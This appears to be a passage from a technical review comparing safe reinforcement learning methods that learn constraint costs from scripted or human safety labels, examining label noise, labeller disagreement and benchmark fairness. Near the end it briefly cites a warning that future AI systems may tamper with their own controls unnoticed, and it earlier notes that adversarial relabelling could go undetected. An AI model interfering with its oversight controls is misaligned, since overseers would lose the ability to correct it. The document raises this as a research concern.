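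Scores also depend on which episodes are labeled. TraCeS collects labels on episodes whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its mean. When Low and colleagues chose 1,000 episodes at random instead, the mean cost rose from 18.0 to 31.1 on Hopper and from 24.3 to 30.8 on BallRun. On the other ten tasks, the cost stayed within budget either way. In a similar test, Chirra and colleagues found that about 1,950 episodes chosen for novelty gave better results than 2,000 chosen at random or by the network's uncertainty.

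Li and colleagues drew PbCRL's offline data, the episodes for its first 18,000 queries, from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, the algorithm they also use as their true-cost baseline. If that agent trained on the true cost, its later episodes would lie close to the budget, where labels are most informative. The true cost would then have influenced which episodes PbCRL learned from, even though PbCRL received only labels. A designer without a known cost function could not collect data this way.

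Even so, the offline data were not enough on Goal, where PbCRL's policy had a cost of 22.7 after the offline stage alone, above the budget of 20. Adding 2,000 queries about the new policy's own episodes and adjusting the dead zone lowered the cost to 18.5. Training PbCRL on 20,000 offline queries would show whether the improvement came from the source of the additional labels or just from their number.

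### What the budget is worth

Low and colleagues say RLSF has partial knowledge of the constraint, because it receives the budget, and TraCeS has zero knowledge. The difference is smaller than these terms suggest, because TraCeS's labels depend on the budget and so contain information about it, even though the method never receives the number. RLSF's usual labels contain no information about a positive budget, so someone has to supply it separately.

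The TraCeS study gave RLSF the budget as well as checkpoint labels. Those labels can also make RLSF flag safe steps after a violation, in which case a limit of 25 flagged steps no longer has a clear meaning.

The Cost-Threshold baseline normally learns its budget. A cleaner test would be to fix that budget at the true value of 25 and change nothing else, which would show how much being given the true budget affects the score.

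### The same task in two studies

On Goal, RLSF came close to the true-cost baseline in its designers' study but did very badly in the PbCRL study. The two studies' conditions differed in several ways.

| Condition on Goal | RLSF's original study | PbCRL's study |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Point | Point |
| Difficulty level | Not named | Not named |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Budget | 40 | 20 |
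| Labels for RLSF | One per step | Segments, length not given |
| Amount of feedback | About 7.9 million labels | At most 20,000 queries |
| Baseline reward; cost | 26.16; 34.19 (best run) | 23.50; 20.70 (mean) |
| RLSF reward; cost | 24.65; 35.08 | 5.78; 8.20 |

The lower budget cannot explain most of the change. RLSF earned 77% less in the second study, while the baseline earned only 10% less, and part of that 10% comes from comparing a best run with a mean. The similar baseline rewards also suggest that the two versions of the task were not very different, though the difficulty level may still have differed.

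Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's failure to labels on long segments, such as whole trajectories. Chirra and colleagues' test supports this, because longer segments produced the same kind of overestimate on the same task. The driving results show a similar pattern. In its original study, RLSF was about as safe with step labels as the true-cost baseline, but Li and colleagues found it too conservative on the blocked-road and lane-change tasks.

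The amount of feedback is harder to separate from segment length. If one query covered a single step, 20,000 queries would cover 20 episodes of Goal, compared with 7,892 in the original study. If one query covered a whole episode, RLSF would have seen more episodes than in the original study, but with far less information about each. Poor results could come from too little data in the first case, and from failing to identify which steps in an episode were unsafe in the second. RLSF's many false alarms on Goal do not show which happened.

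The two studies are therefore compatible. RLSF can recover a good cost on Goal when a script labels every step, but its original result is not evidence that it can do so with coarser labels. RLSF did badly under the PbCRL study's conditions, but it might not do badly with the labels its designers recommend. Running RLSF on Goal with a budget of 20 and segments of 1, 20, 100 and 1,000 steps would show where it starts to fail.

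### Controls for a fair comparison

Researchers should give each method the same number of labels and episodes, counting any used for pretraining. Li and colleagues come closest by capping every method at 20,000 queries, but a query can give one method more information than another. Each pair of episodes in PbCRL's data has a comparison and two safety flags. If each pair counts as one query, PbCRL receives up to three labels per query, while RLSF receives one.

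A second control is to train the same method with a safe-or-unsafe label on every step. Comparing its policies with those from coarse labels would measure how much performance is lost when the method has to infer which steps were unsafe. The true-cost baseline can't measure this because it doesn't have to learn a cost. For TraCeS, putting a checkpoint at every step would not be equivalent, because those labels would show when an episode went over budget but not which earlier steps had used up the budget. For a 500-step episode, there would be only 501 possible outcomes, or about 9 bits.

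Researchers also need a baseline that makes no attempt to locate blame. It could divide the blame for each unsafe episode equally among its $T$ steps, then average the shares that each state and action receives across episodes:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{d_b(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)} .$$

Here $d_g$ and $d_b$ are how often the pair occurs under safe and unsafe labels. If a policy visits states as often as they appear in the labelled data, its expected total under this cost equals the share of labelled episodes that are unsafe. A limit of 0.1 would therefore roughly match TraCeS's target of 90% acceptable episodes.

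This baseline is close to RLSF, which also copies an episode's label to every step but then applies a cut-off at one half. Comparing the two would show what the cut-off contributes. Comparing the baseline with TraCeS, using only end-of-episode labels for both, would show whether TraCeS's more elaborate network is better at identifying which steps made an episode unsafe. None of the three studies reports either comparison.

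With checkpoint labels, the baseline should spread the cost only over the interval in which the verdict changed. On a 1,000-step Ant episode with 20-step intervals, each step in that interval would have 50 times the episode's average cost. The crossing ratio, which compares the recovered cost near the violation with that average, could reach 50 without any learning. TraCeS's ratios above 1 on Ant are therefore weak evidence if they come from labelled episodes. Episodes whose labels were never given to the network are a better test, because the network has to locate the crossing from the robot's behaviour.

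## How well do scripted labels stand in for human ones?

In the TraCeS study, a script adds up the true cost and reports at each checkpoint whether the total has passed 25. A person watching the same robot could not do this. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) showed people clips of similar robots at 100 steps every three seconds. At that speed, a 1,000-step Walker2d episode lasts 30 seconds, and 25 steps above the speed limit last three-quarters of a second in total. A person also could not see the difference between a robot 1% above the limit and one 1% below it.

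Scripts also make it practical to collect large numbers of labels. TraCeS's main result on Walker2d used about 5,700 labelled episodes per training run. At that speed, this is 48 hours of video, and a person labelling it would have to give a verdict every 0.6 seconds. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), contractors spent ten hours giving feedback on about 25,000 video frames. At that pace, people would need about 3,200 hours to label the 7.9 million steps that RLSF's script labelled on Goal. A safe-or-unsafe verdict should be quicker than the graded feedback in that study, but even at ten times the speed, the labelling would take eight working weeks.

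### How a person can differ from the script

People's verdicts can differ from the script's in several ways, and more labels fix only random slips.

| Difference | Example on Circle, with a budget of 25 | Effect of collecting more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The labeller presses the wrong key once in 20 episodes | The errors average out |
| Delay | The labeller stops the robot ten steps after it crosses a wall | The delay remains |
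| Differing standards | One labeller tolerates 15 unsafe steps and another tolerates 35 | The method learns a mixture of the two |
| A different rule | The labeller objects to high speed near a wall but not to a slow drift across it | The method learns the labeller's rule |

If one lenient person labels everything, the network can predict every label correctly and still allow too much cost. Low and colleagues in effect simulated such a person by raising the script's budget to 50, and the policies' mean costs rose well above 25.

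Disagreement between labellers affects the methods differently. Suppose two people each label half the episodes, and one tolerates 15 unsafe steps while the other tolerates 35. For an episode with 16 to 35 unsafe steps, the best estimate of the probability of a safe label is 0.5, which TraCeS turns into a recovered cost of 0.69. TraCeS limits the average recovered cost to 0.105, so at most 15% of episodes can fall in the disputed range, and fewer if any episodes exceed 35 unsafe steps. The policy would therefore mostly follow the stricter person. RLSF with one label per state would follow the majority label for each state.

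Operators' standards can also drift. Low and colleagues mention operators who become stricter over time, and say that highly inconsistent or drifting labels may require extra calibration. TraCeS retrains on old labels along with new ones, so lenient early labels would still influence the network after the operators became stricter.

### Randomly flipped labels

Low and colleagues simulated mistakes by flipping each checkpoint label with a fixed probability during both pretraining and policy training. Each run used 1,000 labelled episodes. The cells give the reward, then the mean true cost, with the cost's standard deviation across policies in brackets.

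| Task | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522; 16.3 (4.7) | 2,607; 15.9 (7.8) | 2,293; 24.4 (14.1) | 2,346; 17.2 (18.9) |
| Hopper | 1,426; 18.0 (4.7) | 1,344; 33.9 (20.6) | 1,373; 27.3 (29.2) | 1,310; 49.0 (55.2) |
| AntRun | 494; 23.0 (4.0) | 469; 21.0 (4.0) | 364; 18.8 (8.4) | 310; 25.8 (15.0) |
| CarRun | 566; 21.4 (4.8) | 544; 17.8 (3.1) | 532; 11.7 (6.7) | 457; 27.4 (35.7) |

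Hopper's mean cost exceeded the budget of 25 with only 5% of labels flipped, while the main effect on AntRun was a drop in reward, which was 37% at the highest noise level. Low and colleagues describe the costs at up to 10% noise as near or below the budget on all four tasks. This is a generous description of Hopper, whose mean cost at 5% noise was 36% over budget, although with eight runs that is only about 1.2 standard errors above it. The clearest effect of noise was to make policies less consistent, with cost varying between them roughly four to twelve times as much at 20% of labels flipped as with clean labels.

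Low and colleagues attribute the lost reward to greater variance in the network's predictions, which makes TraCeS's constraint stricter. A simpler mechanism may matter more. If $p$ is the probability that an episode is acceptable and a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, a network that fits the labels perfectly will predict

$$\hat p=\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,p .$$

If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, an episode that is certain to be safe gets a prediction of $1-\epsilon$ and a recovered cost of $-\log(1-\epsilon)$. This cost is 0.051 at 5% noise, 0.105 at 10% and 0.223 at 20%. Since the limit is 0.105, a policy with no violations only just meets it at 10% noise, and no policy can meet it at 20%. The multiplier $\lambda$ would then keep rising, as it does for RLSF with a budget of zero. Flipping also lowers the variance of the predictions, because it pulls them all towards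 one half. A designer who knew the noise rate could compensate by lowering the required share of acceptable episodes from 0.9 to $\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\times 0.9$, which is 0.74 at 20% noise.

This explains excess caution but not the higher true cost on Hopper, which more likely comes from assigning cost to the wrong states or from unstable training. The Hopper agent also exceeded its cost budget when Low and colleagues chose the labelled episodes at random, so good labels seem to matter more on Hopper than on the other tasks.

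Independent flips are in one respect easier to correct than human mistakes. A violation is permanent under TraCeS's rule, so a lone "violated" between two "not violated" labels must be an error. Taking the majority of each label and its four nearest neighbours would reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, except close to the point where the verdict changes. A person who misses the violation would also mislabel every later checkpoint, and a majority vote among those labels would not correct them.

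In another respect, random flips are harsher than human error, because they are as likely to mislabel an episode with a cost of 300 as one with a cost of 26, whereas a person's mistakes would mostly fall on close cases. So a 10% rate of random flips could be more or less harmful than a 10% rate of human error.

### Stops at the wrong time

Gelo and colleagues model their script on human supervisors who halt a robot, citing a 2023 paper by Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek on learning constraints from such stops. On the highway task, they moved each stop earlier or later by 5, 10 or 15 steps. In a separate test, they flipped the labels of 20% of episodes, removing the stop if the episode was unsafe and adding one at a random step if it was safe. They report that both changes affected the violation rates of Sparse and Hazard more than RCI's.

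RCI has a built-in advantage in the timing test because its network learns to predict whether an episode was stopped, and moving the stop doesn't change that. Sparse puts the whole cost on the stopping step, so a timing error puts all of it on the wrong step.

The simulated shifts are as likely to be early as late, but a person who waits to see a violation always stops the robot late, and one who anticipates trouble tends to stop it early. The simulation may also be missing some late stops. Gelo and colleagues kept each shifted stop within its episode, so if they had already cut the episode at the violation, they could not have moved the stop any later.

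The flipped labels are called adversarial, although the script chose them at random. An adversary could do more damage by, for example, relabelling every collision in one kind of traffic as safe. RCI could not detect this, because its recovered costs are guaranteed to add up to the recorded label, even when that label is wrong.

Returns stayed stable under both kinds of error. Gelo and colleagues attribute this to the noise not changing the recorded rewards, but that can't be the full explanation, because reward on AntRun fell 37% when only the safety labels changed. Safety and reward may conflict less on the highway, where RCI's return was not significantly different from that of a policy trained to ignore safety.

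### One person judging falls

Low and colleagues also tested TraCeS with a human labeller, who watched 150-step runs of HalfCheetah and marked a run as a violation if the robot fell forwards or backwards. They gave each method 100 labelled runs for each of three policies. They turned off the reward, so the policies learned only from the recovered safety signal. The labeller then judged ten new runs per policy without knowing which method had produced them.

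Low and colleagues report averages and standard deviations, which fit only one set of counts for each method.

| Method | Runs without a fall, out of ten, from best policy to worst | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 9, 6, 5 | 66.7% |
| RLSF | 6, 5, 4 | 50.0% |
| Cost-Threshold | 7, 2, 1 | 33.3% |

TraCeS leads RLSF by five runs out of 30, or about 1.25 standard errors when each policy counts as one observation. The best Cost-Threshold policy also did better than two of the three TraCeS policies. The study is therefore too small to rank the methods. It is still a fairer test of RLSF than the rest of the paper, because a single fall makes the whole run unsafe, as RLSF's labelling rule assumes.

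The task also avoids most of what makes human labelling hard, because a fall is easy to see and the labeller doesn't have to count anything. The task has no reward, so a robot that stood still for 150 steps would pass, and the study can't measure conservatism either. If the same person labelled the training runs and judged the final ones, any kind of fall they tended to overlook would go unnoticed in both.

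A script could have detected falls from the angle of the robot's body. Training each method on scripted labels for the same runs would have shown how much difference the human labels made, but the study did not include this comparison, and it had no true cost to score against.

### Contractors in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues used people for more of the training. Their agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching two red blocks. 20 contractors spent 160 hours exploring this world, and a network learned from their recordings to generate realistic video of what would happen next. A contractor then watched short clips of this video and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. A second network learned to predict the curve, and the agent used both networks to plan its actions.

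For hazards, the curve amounted to a safe-or-unsafe label on every frame. The researchers told contractors to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to an edge or block, and never to use the values between that score and zero. Scores for apples depended on distance, and they varied between clips, mainly because distances were hard to judge in blurry video.

On the platform, training with the new method involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which led to more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the falls in the new method's training were mistakes by contractors, who had been told to stay on the platform. Removing the recordings with these falls and repeating the process did not significantly change how safe the final agent was.

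This is good evidence that human feedback can produce a fairly safe agent, but it doesn't compare human feedback with scripted feedback, because the standard algorithm not only received the true reward, including a penalty for each fall, but also learned in a completely different way. The study also doesn't show how much standards differ between people, since only one contractor drew the curves in each of the two rounds.

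The labels were also cleaner than raw human feedback. The researchers trained a small network on the curves, found those it fitted worst, corrected the errors and repeated this until they found no more. This works well for catching occasional slips, but it would miss a consistent misjudgement because the network would learn to fit that too.

Rahtz and colleagues also tried replacing the curves with three labels (good, unsafe and neutral). The agent then struggled to eat even one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple disappearing. Safety labellers would face the same shortage of examples when violations are rare.

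### People and scripts in preference learning

Preference learning has more direct comparisons, though they concern rewards. A labeller sees two short clips and chooses the better one, a network infers a reward for each step, and an algorithm trains a policy on that reward. Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves and compared their choices with those of a script that picked the clip with the higher total reward. They found high disagreement on every task. In one pair, the script chose the clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to its goal but lying on its back.

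Much of this disagreement arose because the researchers' own instructions were to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal, and the script had no such rule.

They then trained three kinds of reward model on both sets of labels. Each cell gives the average score with scripted labels, then with human labels.

| Reward model | Maze tasks | Walking tasks | Robot arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
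| Scores each step separately | 26.3, 20.2 | 79.6, 62.4 | 77.3, 72.8 |
| Recurrent network | 39.0, 24.3 | 85.6, 71.0 | 73.4, 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.0, 49.4 | 80.1, 83.7 | 77.6, 74.7 |

The Preference Transformer, which takes earlier steps into account and gives some steps more weight than others, scored about the same with human and scripted labels. The other two models did worse with human labels on all three groups of tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that their script adds up the rewards of separate steps with equal weight, as the simplest model assumes.

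The safety scripts have a similar bias. Cost-Threshold and PbCRL both model a verdict as depending on the sum of separate step costs, and the scripts produce their labels from the same kind of sum. Tests with scripted labels may therefore overstate how well these two methods would do with human labels. A person's verdict could depend on what happened earlier or on one alarming moment, which would favour a network with memory, such as the one in TraCeS.

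A larger study, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), found smaller differences on average. It recruited about 100 crowd workers with no robotics experience. Across three driving scenarios, policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for policies trained on scripted labels. Most of this gap came from a left turn across traffic, where the rates were 70% and 52%. Policies trained on a hand-written reward with eight components averaged 70% across the three scenarios. *Uni-RLHF* also describes the policies trained on human feedback as more conservative and more careful to follow the rules.

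However, the result depends on how the labels are used. On walking tasks, with a reward model that scores steps separately, policies trained with implicit Q-learning scored 73.3 using the crowd's labels and 73.7 using the script's. Policies trained with TD3BC scored 51.9 using the crowd's labels and 74.8 using the script's. When TD3BC was paired with a transformer reward model instead, the crowd's labels gave the higher score, 71.8 compared with 63.3.

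Human labels can train better policies than scripted ones, even when the policies are judged by the same game score the script uses to choose between clips. In the video game Breakout, policies trained on the crowd's labels scored 33.5 points, while those trained on scripted labels scored 3.0. One possible reason is that when neither clip contains any points, the script has no basis for choosing, but a person can still see which player is about to miss the ball.

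Yuan and colleagues also measured agreement between workers and experts on the left-turn task. It reached 98% after they gave workers five worked examples and discarded work that scored badly on a small set checked by experts. This figure doesn't show how well either group would match a script. The filtering removes some real differences in standards along with careless mistakes.

Researchers still usually test new methods with scripted labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten scripted comparisons per task and uses a video model to infer thousands more by matching similar-looking clips. The same technique might make it possible to infer many safety labels from a few human ones. It would probably be least reliable at the boundary between safe and unsafe states, because a robot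 just inside a wall looks almost the same as one just outside it.

### From preferences to safety verdicts

Comparisons are also less affected than safety verdicts by how strict each person is. Suppose three people tolerate 15, 25 and 35 unsafe steps, and they watch one episode with 20 and another with 30. The strictest person calls both unsafe, the most lenient calls both safe, and the third accepts only the first episode, but all three would agree that the first is safer. Because a constraint depends on exactly where the line between safe and unsafe is, the preference studies support PbCRL's use of comparisons more than its use of safe-or-unsafe flags.

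Brief events also matter more for safety. Someone who misses one clumsy step in a three-second clip will often still choose the better walker, but under RLSF's rule, missing a single unsafe step can change the label of a whole episode. The scores in these studies measure task success, so a policy can score well while breaking a safety rule.

### Which standard should a score use?

When a person and the benchmark disagree, the person may have made a mistake or may have a different view of what is unsafe. Researchers can tell these apart by showing the person the same clip again later and by asking other people. People usually correct a mistake on a second viewing, so a disagreement that persists probably reflects a different standard.

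Scoring a method against the benchmark's cost makes sense when a script produced the labels from that cost. With human labels, the same scoring can penalise a method for learning what people taught it. In Rahtz and colleagues' study, contractors marked frames as unsafe when the agent was too close to the edge, but the researchers counted only falls. A network that copied the contractors perfectly would seem to raise a false alarm whenever the agent came near the edge without falling.

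A better test for human labels is to compare the method's verdicts with new ones from people who did not label the training data. Disagreement between people limits the score a method can reasonably get. If two people each make independent errors on 5% of episodes, they agree only 90.5% of the time, so a method that agrees with one of them 90% of the time does about as well as another person would.

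Human judgments should not always override scripted labels, though. Instruments measure speed and contact force better than a viewer can, and a speed known to be dangerous is still dangerous when a person fails to notice it. Rahtz and colleagues also warn that future AI systems may interfere with their own controls in ways that people can't recognise.

People's judgement matters more when acceptable behaviour depends on context, as in Low and colleagues' example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid an animal. In such cases, a fixed cost only approximates what people want. The benchmarks also contain debatable choices. For example, hitting the vase in the first level of Goal adds no cost. If most people who watched it happen called it unsafe, it might be best to change the benchmark.
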